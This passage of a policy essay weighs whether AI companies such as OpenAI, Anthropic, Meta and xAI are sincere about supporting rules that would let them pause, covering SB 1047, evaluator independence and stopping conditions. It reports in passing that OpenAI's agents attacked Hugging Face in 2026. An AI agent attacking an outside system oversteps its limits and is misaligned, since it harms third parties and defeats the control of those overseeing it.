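Meta has probably done the most to resist regulation. Zuckerberg does not want a slowdown, so Meta is hardly being hypocritical when it fights rules that might cause one. A critic can still argue that Meta is wrong, or that its opposition is the best evidence that voluntary pacing will fail.

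xAI, SpaceX's AI unit, has both supported and opposed AI regulation. Musk supported SB 1047 when the other big companies opposed it, and xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Code. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has nothing to do with pausing, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that xAI is hypocritical about rules that would protect a company that pauses.

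### The companies' replies

The companies most often reply that a patchwork of state laws cannot bind every rival. That holds for foreign labs and where states write very different rules, but it was a poor argument against SB 1047, which would have covered every American frontier lab that did business in California. Lehane now argues that matching state laws can create a national baseline for Congress to adopt later, which he calls "reverse federalism". If this approach works for transparency laws, it could also work for a law that blocks dangerous releases.

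The companies also say that a bad rule can be worse than none. Amodei's point about compliance effort is a good argument against detailed checklists, especially in 2024, when nobody knew which dangers would appear first. It is a weaker argument against giving a regulator the power to stop a model, because that regulator does not need to predict every test in advance. SB 1047 also let each developer write its own safety protocol. A company that thinks a bill is bad can propose a better one. In 2024 OpenAI instead endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the federal testing body now called CAISI a permanent legal basis but would not have required any lab to hold back a model.

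The third defence is that the evidence changed in 2026, and it did, most obviously with Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's support for bills it had not previously endorsed fits this explanation. Companies should be able to change their minds without critics treating every change as proof of bad faith.

But politics also changed. Voters turned against the industry and Democrats won Congress, and a company that expects a strict law later has a reason to support a mild one now. The explanation also doesn't fit Anthropic's draft well, which came out after the attacks. OpenAI wrote its June blueprint before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it could make its case more convincing by revising the blueprint to let the evaluator block a release.

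### What the critics say a sincere company would do

A company can bind itself without waiting for Congress by putting a firm stopping condition in its SB 53 framework. Lehane says OpenAI's policy already requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but under that wording OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A condition tied to a specific event, such as an attack on an outside system, would leave much less to its judgement.

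The companies can answer that such a condition binds only the lab that adopts it, so it leaves competitors free to keep racing. They are right, so the condition cannot replace a law. But it would burden a lab little unless its own models misbehaved, and then the lab would have good reasons of its own to stop. If a lab asks for legal protection to pause but refuses even this condition, it has not shown that it wants to pause.

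Other critics think the rules that the companies do support amount to self-regulation. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does, and that evaluators who depend on the labs for their pay or their next job will not be a real check. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the labs pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Cimino conceded that Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a lab picks the evaluator most likely to approve its model. Stanciuc similarly complains that a well-funded lab already follows every rule on OpenAI's list.

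A rule that careful labs already follow can still be useful, because it also binds the careless ones. Mandatory audits would change little at Anthropic but might change a good deal at a competitor that had never allowed them. They would not slow down a lab that passed them, though, so they would not give the companies the protection they say they need. Only a government power over release or training could do that. Cimino said in October that Anthropic would spend the coming months working out how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his proposals that month include a power over release or training.
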